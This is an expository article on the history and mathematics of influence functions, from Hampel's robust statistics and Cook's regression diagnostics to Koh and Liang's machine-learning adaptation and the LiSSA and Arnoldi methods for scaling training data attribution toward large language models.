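# Influence functions and Kronecker-factored curvature: from robust statistics and optimization to tracing language model behaviour

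## Background: how robust statistics measured the pull of one observation

An influence function is a formula that estimates how much a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or slightly less. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis as part of robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. Machine-learning researchers adapted it to trained models in 2017, and by 2023 they had applied it to language models with 52 billion parameters. They use it there to score training examples by how much each contributed to something the model does, a task called training data attribution.

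Applying the thesis's ideas to a language model also required Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), an approximation that optimization researchers had developed to train neural networks faster. Neither line of work began with AI safety in mind. Most of the concepts already existed in 1970s statistics, and they are easiest to learn there, on data small enough to work through by hand.

### Five numbers

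The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Without the 10 it is 2.5, so removing that observation changes the mean by −1.5. The influence estimate of this change is −(10 − 4)/5 = −1.2, which uses only the distance from the 10 to the mean and the number of observations, so the mean need not be recalculated. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and the missing 0.3 can be explained exactly with a few definitions.

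The mean is an estimator, a rule for estimating a parameter from data. A parameter is a quantity θ in a model whose value is chosen by fitting the model to data. The model behind a mean has one parameter, the value around which the observations scatter. A regression has several, and a large language model has billions. To fit the parameters, we choose a loss, a penalty on each data point that grows as the model fits that point worse, and find the parameter values with the smallest average loss. For an observation x, the loss ½(x − θ)² gives the mean, while |x − θ| gives the median, the middle value when the observations are sorted by size.

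The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as θ rises. Under the squared loss an observation x has the gradient θ − x, so at θ = 4 the five observations have gradients 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6. These add up to zero, which is why 4 is the best fit: a tiny move in either direction lowers the loss on some points as much as it raises it on others. The Hessian is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature, and measures how fast the slope changes as θ changes. Here each observation has a curvature of 1, so the total is 5. With many parameters, the gradient becomes a vector with one slope per parameter, and the Hessian becomes a square matrix.

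Without the 10, the other four gradients add up to 6 at θ = 4, so 4 is no longer the lowest point of the curve. Each unit that θ moves down reduces that sum by 4, because four observations remain, so θ has to fall by 6/4 = 1.5 to bring the sum to zero. The influence estimate is 6/5 = 1.2, and it differs only because it uses the old curvature, which still includes the 10.

Removing one example, fitting again and measuring the change is leave-one-out retraining. It is the direct way to find out what a data point did, and it costs one new fit per data point. For a mean that is trivial. For a model that takes weeks to train it is out of the question, and this is the main attraction of an estimate that uses only quantities from the single fit one already has. For the five numbers both are easy:

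| Observation removed | Mean of the rest | Exact change in mean | Influence estimate | Exact change in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | +0.75 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | +0.25 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Each influence estimate for the mean is four fifths of the exact change, so the estimates rank the observations correctly but understate the changes.

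The median of the full data is 3, and removing either the 10 or the 4 moves it to 2.5. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted data, so an extreme value has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side. If the 10 were 1000 instead, the mean would be 202 but the median would still be 3.

Removing an observation can also be treated as gradually reducing its weight to zero. If the 10 has weight w and the other observations each have weight 1, the mean is (10 + 10w)/(4 + w), which is 4 at w = 1 and 2.5 at w = 0. The slope of this curve at w = 1 is 1.2. Lowering the weight to 0.9 changes the mean by −0.122, and the slope predicts −0.12. At w = 0.5 the true change is −0.667 and the prediction is −0.6. At w = 0 the true change is −1.5 and the prediction is −1.2, so the error has grown to 0.3. An influence function is the slope at w = 1, and using it to predict a deletion means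 following the tangent line from w = 1 to w = 0.

### Hampel's definition

Hampel's step was to treat an estimator as a function of a whole distribution instead of a list of numbers. Write F for the distribution of the data and T(F) for the value that the estimator T takes on it. Then mix in a small share ε of observations that all sit at one value x. If δₓ is the distribution with all its mass on x, the mixture is (1 − ε)F + εδₓ. The influence function of T at x is the limit of

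( T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F) ) / ε

as ε goes to 0. In words, it is the change in the estimate per unit of contamination at x, when the contamination is vanishingly small. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, called it essentially the first derivative of an estimator, and used it to study how estimators behave close to a strict model of the data.

The influence function of the mean is x − μ, where μ is the mean of F. The mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε gives x − μ for every ε, so this is also the limit. An observation's influence is therefore its signed distance from the mean, which can be arbitrarily large. In the five-number example, the influence of the 10 is 6. Each observation has one fifth of the total weight, so the estimated change in the mean from removing the 10 is −6/5.

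For the median, suppose F has a smooth density f and median m, so that half of F lies below m. Put the contamination at some x above m. The new median t satisfies (1 − ε)F(t) = ½, where F(t) is the share of the original distribution below t. For small ε, this means F(t) ≈ ½ + ε/2. Near m, the share below t grows at the rate f(m), so t lies above m by about ε/(2f(m)). The influence function is therefore 1/(2f(m)) for every x above the median and, by the same argument, −1/(2f(m)) for every x below it. It is bounded, and moving x from just above the median out to a million doesn't change it.

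Hampel called the worst case the gross-error sensitivity, which is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all possible observations x. It is infinite for the mean, but only about 1.25σ for the median of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Hampel's influence function measures an estimator's precision as well as its resistance to outliers, and it shows that the median is less precise than the mean on clean normal data. In his obituary of Hampel for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Hans Künsch notes that the expected value of the function's square is the estimator's asymptotic variance, meaning its variance in large samples multiplied by the sample size. For normal data, this is σ² for the mean and about (1.25σ)², or 1.57σ², for the median. The median therefore needs about 57% more observations to match the mean's precision.

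Hampel wanted the influence function for the central problem of his Berkeley thesis, which was to find the estimator with the least asymptotic variance among those whose influence function stays under a fixed bound. At Göttingen, his professor Konrad Jacobs had shown him Peter Huber's 1964 paper, the founding work on robust estimation. For the centre of a normal distribution, the solution is an estimator of the type Huber had proposed, which keeps the squared loss for observations near the centre and caps the gradient of those further out. With a cap of 3, the five numbers give an estimate of 3.25. The 10 would have a gradient of −6.75 there, but the cap reduces it to −3, which balances the other four gradients' total of +3. Changing the 10 to 1000 leaves the estimate at 3.25.

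Simon Newcomb's 66 nineteenth-century measurements of the speed of light show the same contrast in real data. Two of the readings are far below the rest. In the coded units statisticians use for these data, dropping both moves the mean from 26.2 to 27.75. The 10% trimmed mean, which discards a tenth of the observations at each end before averaging, moves only from 27.43 to 27.67. Replacing the lowest reading, −44, with −1000 lowers the mean to 11.73 but leaves the trimmed mean unchanged.

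Huber later called the influence function "perhaps the most useful heuristic tool of robust statistics". The word "heuristic" fits because a derivative describes only small disturbances. For large ones, Hampel paired it with the breakdown point, the largest share of arbitrarily bad observations an estimator can tolerate before they can move its value without limit. The breakdown point is one half for the median and zero for the mean.

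An influence estimate depends on the fit changing smoothly with the weights, and it can be badly off where the fit jumps. The median of the five numbers is an example. Reducing the weight of the 10 from 1 to 0.9 leaves the median at exactly 3, so the slope is zero. The influence estimate for deleting the 10 is therefore also zero, but deleting it moves the median by −0.5. The formula 1/(2f(m)) assumed a smooth density, which five separate points don't have.

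### The general formula: inverse curvature times gradient

The mean, Huber's estimator and least-squares regression all minimize a loss, as does neural network training. If the loss is smooth enough, the same derivation gives the influence function for all of them.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on data point z, and let θ̂ be the parameter vector that minimizes the average loss over n data points. Give one point z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimize is now the average loss plus εL(z, θ). The minimum shifts to some θ̂(ε). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

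(average gradient at θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so one can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the first term gives the Hessian H of the average loss times the rate at which θ̂(ε) moves. The second gives the gradient on z. Hence H × (rate of change) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and

rate of change of θ̂ = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient measures the data point's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. Removing the point lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is +(1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). For the observation 10, the gradient is −6, H is 1 and n is 5, which again gives −1.2.

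The derivation assumed that the fitted parameters are at a true minimum, that the loss can be differentiated twice and that H has an inverse. A linear regression with more observations than coefficients usually meets these conditions, but a trained neural network often does not.

A version of this formula for a single parameter appears in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum dated June 30. Jaeckel's purpose was to find out how far to trust an estimate, which had little to do with outliers. The ordinary jackknife, already a standard tool, omits each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and combines the results to estimate its variance and correct its bias. Omitting an observation sets its weight to zero. Jaeckel lowered the weight only slightly and took the limit, which replaced n recalculations with n derivatives. For estimates that solve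 an equation, as maximum-likelihood estimates do, the derivative is the observation's own term in the equation (the gradient) divided by the average slope of all the terms (the curvature), with a minus sign.

The variance estimate is then the sum of the squared derivatives divided by n². For the five numbers, the derivatives are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, their squares add up to 50, and the estimated variance of the mean is 50/25 = 2. The ordinary jackknife gives 2.5, as does the textbook formula. The ratio of the two estimates is again four fifths, and it approaches 1 as the sample grows. Jaeckel proved that under suitable smoothness conditions both versions converge to the correct asymptotic variance, and suggested that the choice between them would probably depend on which was easier to compute.

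The memo credits Hampel's thesis with the name "influence curve" for the derivative and connects the two projects. Hampel's function depends on the true distribution F, which is unknown, and the jackknife estimates that function from the data alone. The memo also uses the chain rule to extend influence beyond the parameters. If the quantity of interest is a smooth function of the estimate, its derivative with respect to a data point's weight is the estimate's derivative times the slope of that function. Calculating influence on a prediction, or on a language model's output, depends on this step.

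Jaeckel's way of avoiding recalculation was still in use in 2019, when Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues applied a linear approximation in the weights to cross-validation and the bootstrap in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. Both methods assess a model by fitting it many times, which becomes slow on large data sets.

### Deletion in least squares

For linear regression there is no need to approximate, because the effect of deleting an observation has an exact formula. Each observation i consists of an outcome yᵢ and a vector xᵢ of p explanatory values, counting the constant. Stack the vectors as rows of a matrix X, and let b be the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Two quantities then describe an observation. Its residual, rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀb, is how far the fitted line misses it. Its leverage, hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the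 explanatory values. It is large for observations in sparse regions, far from the others. The exact change in the coefficients on deleting observation i is

−(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

For the influence estimate, put the squared loss into the general formula. The Hessian of the average loss is XᵀX/n and the gradient on observation i is −xᵢrᵢ, so the estimated change is

−(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ.

The two expressions differ only by the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). A mean is a regression on only a constant, so here XᵀX is 5 and every leverage is 1/5. The factor is therefore 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and 1.25 × −1.2 = −1.5.

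The factor is needed because every observation pulls the fit towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller. The 10 lies 6 away from the mean of all five observations, which it helped to raise, but 7.5 away from 2.5, the mean of the other four. In least squares, the residual is always (1 − hᵢ) times the error that the model would make on that observation if it were fitted without it, so dividing by 1 − hᵢ recovers that error. The influence estimate uses the smaller residual without this correction.

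Jaeckel's memo expands the effect of lowering a weight into a series of first-order, second-order and higher terms, and the gap is the sum of every term after the first. For the observation of 10, the terms are −1.2, −0.24, −0.048 and so on, each a fifth of the one before, and they add up to −1.5. In regression, the ratio between successive terms is the leverage, so the first term misses 1% of the true change at a leverage of 0.01 and half of it at 0.5. At a leverage of 1, the fit passes exactly through the observation whatever its outcome, so the residual and the influence estimate are both zero, even though the regression without that observation no longer has a unique solution.

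### Finding the observations that drive a regression

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, set out to help an analyst with a fitted regression decide which observations deserve a second look. Plots of the residuals were the common check, and other statisticians had pointed out that the variances of the residuals, which reflect leverage, held further information. That left two numbers per observation and no rule for combining them. Cook's solution was to ask how far the whole coefficient vector moves when an observation goes, and to measure the distance against the uncertainty in the coefficients themselves. The result, which statisticians now call Cook's distance, is

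Dᵢ = (tᵢ²/p) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where tᵢ is the studentized residual, that is, the residual divided by its standard error. The first factor measures how badly the observation fits, and the second how much say it has in the fit. Since the formula rests on the exact deletion result, it needs no refitting and makes no approximation.

Cook's first illustration has four hypothetical observations whose studentized residuals are 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196 and whose leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The quantity tᵢ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) equals 9 for all four, although an analyst who looked only at residuals would worry about the last and not the first. In a regression with 3 coefficients and 27 observations, deleting any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence region. Cook's rule of thumb was that in an uncomplicated analysis no single deletion should move the estimate beyond about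 the 10% region. By that standard, the 10 among the five numbers is a serious case, because its distance is 0.9 and deleting it moves the mean to the edge of a 60% interval.

Cook's main example with real data was a set of American economic data published by the economist James Longley, which covers total employment and six explanatory variables for the 16 years from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 has the largest residual, and 1962 has the highest leverage. Cook's distance is largest for 1951, which ranks third by studentized residual and second by leverage. Deleting 1951 moves the estimated coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

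The published figures are also enough to test the influence estimate on real data, a comparison that Cook did not make. Putting the estimated change in place of the exact one multiplies each distance by (1 − hᵢ)²:

| Year | Studentized residual (size) | Leverage | Cook's distance | Same measure from the influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.70 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.095 |
| 1951 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.091 |
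| 1956 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.103 |
| 1962 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.045 |

In the estimated ranking, the most influential year falls to third place and 1956 comes first. With the five numbers, all the leverages were equal, so the estimate was too small by the same proportion everywhere and the ranking was still correct. Here the leverages differ, so the shortfall varies from year to year and is largest for the observations an analyst most needs to find. Fitting seven coefficients to sixteen observations is an extreme case, but it shows that a ranking by estimated influence can go wrong even in a well-behaved linear model.

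Cook's other example, the Hald data, has no observation as influential as the one for 1951. It has 13 observations and four explanatory variables. Deleting the observation with the largest distance, 0.31, moves the coefficients only to the edge of the 10% confidence region.

Towards the end of the paper, Cook narrowed the measure from all the coefficients to any combination of them that interests an analyst. One such combination is the model's prediction at a chosen point, for which the measure gives the effect of observation i on that prediction. Later researchers asked a similar question about language models, where the chosen point is a query, usually a prompt together with the model's completion.

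Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, explicitly tied these diagnostics to Hampel's idea. They worried that a fitted model may reflect the unusual features of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. They wanted analysts to find such cases and use their knowledge of the problem to decide what to do about them. Hampel's approach was different, since a robust estimator limits the damage from an outlier automatically. With a diagnostic, a person examines the outlier and may conclude that it is a recording error or that it is the most informative observation in the set. Training data attribution likewise leaves people to decide what to do about the influential examples it finds.

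Cook and Weisberg also considered groups of cases, where intuition from single deletions can fail. Among the five numbers, removing the 4 alone leaves the mean unchanged, and its influence is zero. But removing both the 4 and the 10 lowers the mean by 2, to 2, while removing the 10 alone lowers it by only 1.5. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates, so for the pair it is −1.2 + 0 = −1.2. The error is 0.8 for the pair, compared with 0.3 for the 10 alone.

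Their worked example came from a cloud-seeding experiment in Florida. In a regression with 24 cases and 10 coefficients, somewhat larger than either of Cook's, the average leverage would be 10/24, or about 0.42, because leverages always add up to the number of coefficients. For a case of average leverage, the influence estimate would capture only 58% of the true effect. There is little reason to accept that error at this size, since the matrix to invert is only 10 by 10, the exact formula takes almost no computation, and even 24 separate refits are feasible. The two authors later treated the subject at book length in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), when exact deletion was still easy to compute. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the same matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many for any computer to store or invert.

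## The 2017 adaptation to machine-learning models

Cook and Weisberg worked with regressions small enough to compute the effect of every deletion exactly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, similarly asked which training examples are responsible for a particular prediction by an image classifier or other machine-learning model. Most of these models have no exact deletion formula, and retraining once per example takes too much computation, so they used a derivative to approximate the effect of a deletion. The formula for this derivative was decades old. They added a way to compute it for models with many parameters and tested how well it works when its assumptions fail.

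### From a training example to a test prediction

Koh and Liang started, like the general derivation above, from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Let Δ be the shift in the parameters when training point z gets extra weight ε. For a small shift, each gradient at the new minimum is roughly its old value plus its curvature times Δ. The average gradient was zero at the old minimum θ̂, which leaves

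ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0.

The term ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ is a product of two small quantities. Dropping it and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

This amounts to one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a parabola and moves to the parabola's lowest point. Because of the dropped term, the estimate for removing the 10 from the five numbers was −1.2 instead of −1.5.

Few people want to know how a single parameter of a neural network moves, so the next step is to translate the shift into a change in the loss on a test point. By the chain rule, which Jaeckel had already used for this purpose, that change is the test point's own gradient times Δ. The influence of z on the loss at z_test, per unit of extra weight, is therefore

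−∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted change in loss on the test point if z were removed. A positive value means the model would do worse on that point without z, so z was helpful.

This second step adds another error. Suppose the test point is 5 and the model is the mean of the five numbers, which is 4. The test gradient is 4 − 5 = −1, and the predicted effect of removing the 10 is (1/5) × (−1) × (−6) = +1.2. The loss actually rises from 0.5 to 3.125, an increase of 2.625. The error in the predicted shift accounts for 0.3 of the missing 1.425. The other 1.125 comes from the curvature of the test loss, which a straight-line prediction ignores. With tens of thousands of training points, removing one usually moves the parameters so little that both errors are small.

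### What the two gradients and the curvature contribute

Logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of the inputs, makes the parts of the formula easy to see. Write the labels as y = 1 and y = −1, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. The model gives the correct label the probability σ(yθᵀx), so σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability it gives to the wrong one. The influence is then

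−y_test y × σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) × σ(−yθᵀx) × x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) comes from the training gradient. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to a training example's correct label, the factor is 0.01. If it assigns probability 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so the badly fitted example has 80 times as much influence, other things being equal. The factor σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) comes from the test gradient and is the same for every training example, so it changes the size of the influences on a test point but not their order.

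The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are after the inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the training data. Suppose each image has two pixels that are usually bright or dark together, so that H has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. The curvature is 1.9 when both weights move together, because that change raises the loss on many training images, and only 0.1 when they move in opposite directions. For the images (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), the ordinary dot product is +0.4, which suggests that they are alike, but with H⁻¹ in between, the product is about −2.8. The shared brightness contributes about +0.4. The contrast between the pixels contributes −3.2, because the images have opposite contrasts and moving the weights in that direction has little effect on the loss for other data. If both images have the same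 label, training on one makes the model worse on the other.

Koh and Liang saw this in a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7. Including the inverse Hessian showed that many of the 7s were harmful. Leaving out the training-loss factor made many images with almost no influence appear highly influential.

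### Avoiding the full Hessian

With n training points and p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For 55,000 points and 7,840 parameters, that is about 4 × 10¹² operations, which a computer can manage. With a million parameters, p³ alone is 10¹⁸, and the Hessian has a trillion entries.

The formula uses H⁻¹ only in a product with a vector. Koh and Liang first compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product for the test point, s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), and then take the dot product of s with each training example's gradient. Starting from the training gradients would require a separate inverse-Hessian-vector product for each training example.

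Finding s without storing the p × p matrix H requires an efficient way to multiply H by a vector. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) provided one for neural networks. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Pearlmutter differentiated the equations for the gradient along that direction, which gives Hv exactly and takes about as much computation as another gradient.

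The conjugate gradient method, a standard solver from numerical linear algebra, uses these products to compute H⁻¹v. It finds the vector t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. The slope of this expression is Ht − v, so at the minimum t = H⁻¹v. An exact answer can take p steps, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. However, each step requires one product with H, which means going through the whole training set.

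LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, replaces the full training set with random samples. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, built it on a familiar series. For a number h between 0 and 1,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

For h = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The same series holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and one can add up its terms recursively. Let v be the test gradient, start with s₀ = v, and repeat

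sⱼ = v + (I − Hⱼ)sⱼ₋₁.

Here I is the identity matrix and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on one training example, drawn at random for step j. Each Hⱼ is a poor estimate of H, but the estimates are correct on average, so the expected value of sⱼ approaches H⁻¹v. Averaging several independent runs reduces the noise. If the curvature is too large for the series to converge, one first scales down the loss.

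The number of steps this takes depends on the flattest directions. The average error falls below 1% after six steps where the scaled curvature is 0.5, but only after about 460 where it is 0.01. The inverse also magnifies flat directions most, so the parts of the answer that can matter most converge last.

Agarwal and colleagues developed their recursion to train models, not to trace predictions. They wanted to solve convex problems (those whose loss has a single valley) with the fast convergence of Newton's method and as little computation per step as ordinary gradient methods. Their fast products worked only for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Koh and Liang used Pearlmutter's products instead, which let them apply the recursion to any model whose loss can be differentiated twice. All three tools came from numerical computing and second-order optimization,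 which uses curvature as well as slope to fit a model.

### Tests against retraining

The first test was a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of pixel and digit. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They retrained the model without each of these images in turn and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. The predictions were close whether Koh and Liang computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product with conjugate gradients or with LiSSA. For LiSSA, they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each, for a total of 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

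Logistic regression satisfies the theory's assumptions. As a harder case, Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, on a tenth of MNIST. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added 0.01 to every eigenvalue, a correction called damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

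Influence functions should still work to some extent away from a minimum. The average gradient g is not zero there, so a Newton step after upweighting a training example z by ε has two parts. The first, −H⁻¹g, continues the unfinished training and is the same for every z. The second is ε times the usual influence of z on the parameters. We can therefore still compare the influence of different training examples, provided the parameters are close to a minimum.

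The correlation of 0.86 is good evidence for that network but weak evidence for large ones. The network was tiny, and each retraining run started from the parameters already found and lasted 30,000 steps, which kept the new model close to the old one. Later tests on deeper networks found much worse agreement.

Koh and Liang also tested the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which has a sharp corner. The second derivative of this loss doesn't indicate when an example is close to the corner, and the influence estimates were far too large. When they computed influence from a slightly rounded version of the loss but kept the same trained model, the correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining rose to 0.95. This is encouraging for neural networks, many of which contain similar corners.

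### Finding the data behind an error

Koh and Liang then used the scores to look for faults they had planted in training data. One model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features of about 20,000 patients. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They deleted 20 who were not readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the resulting model wrongly classified many children in the test set.

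Influence scores revealed the problem, but the model's coefficients did not, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child whom the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted made the error more likely, and the fourth made it less likely.

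The second case was spam detection with 4,147 training emails, a tenth of which had deliberately flipped labels. With no test error to trace, Koh and Liang scored each email by its influence on its own loss, since an example that the model could fit only by training on it may well have a wrong label. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss, and much faster than checking at random. The improvement over training loss justifies the extra computation, because finding the loss alone takes almost no computation.

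Influence functions can also show that models giving the same answer rely on different training data. A support vector machine and a neural network both correctly classified a test photograph of a fish. The support vector machine relied on training images with similar pixels, and nearly all the helpful ones showed fish, but some of the neural network's most helpful training images showed dogs. The same formula can also show how vulnerable a model is to altered training data.

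### Language data and the cost of each query

Researchers soon applied the method to text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced gender bias in GloVe, a system that represents each word as a vector learned from how often words occur near each other. They wanted to estimate how removing each document from the corpus would change a bias score, such as how much more closely science was associated with male words than with female words. LiSSA was too slow, so they held part of the model fixed, which split the Hessian into a separate small block for each word. With 75-dimensional vectors, each block is 75 by 75 and easy to invert. The predicted changes in bias agreed closely with those from retraining. However, the shortcut relied on the simple structure of GloVe's loss, and a deep network's Hessian doesn't split into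 such small blocks.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) returned to LiSSA for BERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers. They trained it to classify the sentiment of sentences and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (inference). To check the influence scores, they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported each prediction and retrained the model. Average confidence in the original prediction fell by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference. Removing the examples that most opposed a prediction had a much smaller effect than removing those that supported it, and for sentiment the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

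In the inference task, BERT correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that the scores ranked as most supportive of this answer had mostly the same words in both sentences, and in one pair the sentences were identical. None involved managers or the passive voice. The model may therefore have reached the right answer by counting shared words. Han and colleagues cautioned that if a model exploits such a shortcut, the shortcut should appear among the influential examples, but its appearance there doesn't prove that the model exploits it.

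To make the experiment feasible, they had to use only 10,000 training examples per task and train only the last four layers and the output layer. Even so, scoring those examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. Each LiSSA run had 2,500 steps with eight examples per step, or 20,000 Hessian-vector products for single examples. That is twice the number of training examples, so the inverse product required at least as much computation as two passes over the data, and they had to repeat it for each new test input.

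Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, measured the delay at a larger scale. With 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples, one query took more than two hours. Computing training gradients took most of that time, so they scored only the examples whose internal representations were closest to the query's. This cut the time to 10.9 minutes with 1,000 candidates and 14.7 minutes with 10,000. The small difference implies that the inverse product alone took about ten minutes. Better LiSSA settings and four processors cut the total for 1,000 candidates to about a minute and a half.

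With the shortcut, even a list of 5,000 candidates contained only about 20% of the most influential examples, so the fastest search must have missed at least four fifths of them. Speeding up the inverse product harmed the results much less.

### Reusing the curvature: the Arnoldi method

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, avoided a new solve for each query by computing a reusable summary of the Hessian. They began with a random vector v and multiplied it by H again and again, giving v, Hv, H²v and so on. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature. Arnoldi iteration, a numerical method from 1951, combines these vectors into a set of perpendicular directions and a small matrix that describes how H acts on them. From that matrix they obtained approximations to the largest eigenvalues λᵢ of H and their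 eigenvectors gᵢ. Influence, apart from the sign, then becomes a short sum:

Σᵢ (gᵢ · ∇L(z_test)) (gᵢ · ∇L(z)) / λᵢ.

They typically ran 200 iterations and kept between 10 and 100 directions. Each example then needs only one number per direction, and every query uses the same directions.

An obvious objection is that the method keeps the wrong directions. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, directions with the largest eigenvalues in H have the smallest in its inverse, so the influence formula gives them the least weight. In the two-pixel example, keeping only the steeper direction would give +0.4 instead of −2.8, which has the wrong sign. Schioppa and colleagues replied that gradient updates during training tend to line up with the steep directions, and that estimates along flat directions are unreliable because the variance caused by noise in H grows as 1/λ².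 They also tried working with the flattest directions and got worse results. The approximation therefore leaves out part of the correct answer to reduce noise, and only experiments can show whether this is worthwhile.

One experiment looked for mislabelled MNIST images with a network of 800,000 parameters. A score of 100 would mean that a method ranked every mislabelled image above every correct one:

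| Method | Uses curvature | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | Yes | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | Yes | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Random projection, 100 directions | No | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | No | 42 | 98.7 |

Arnoldi was thousands of times faster than LiSSA at scoring and nearly as accurate. But TracIn, which other researchers had proposed in 2020, beat both without using the Hessian. It averages the dot products of gradients at several points during training. Random projection, which compares gradients along random directions and ignores curvature, did slightly better than Arnoldi in the same time. These times leave out the one-off step of finding the Arnoldi directions, which took about six minutes in a run that kept ten of them.

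Arnoldi did better on translation. In detecting deliberately mismatched German–English sentence pairs, it reached an average precision of 54, compared with about 31 for random projection. Schioppa and colleagues then scored 100 million noisy pairs from the web and trained a translation model on the 10% with the lowest influence on their own loss. The model scored 30.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. Training on all the pairs gave 17.8, and selecting the same share by random projection gave 28.6. Most of the gain therefore came from filtering by gradients, and a smaller part from using the curvature.

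The largest model was a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, and finding the top 200 eigenvalues for it took 15 hours. In a test with mislabelled images, Arnoldi did only slightly better than random projection, and Schioppa and colleagues suggested that curvature might be unnecessary for that task.

No one had applied influence functions to a larger model before *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, to compute H⁻¹v for a single v. Each query has a different v, so the whole computation has to be repeated. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, where even one gradient is a large computation, a study of dozens of queries would need hundreds of thousands of steps before scoring any training data.

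The directions found by Arnoldi iteration can be reused, but each contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, 200 directions would contain about 10 trillion numbers and still cover only the directions of highest curvature. For larger models, researchers needed a description of the curvature that they could compute once, store in far less space and invert in the flat directions too.

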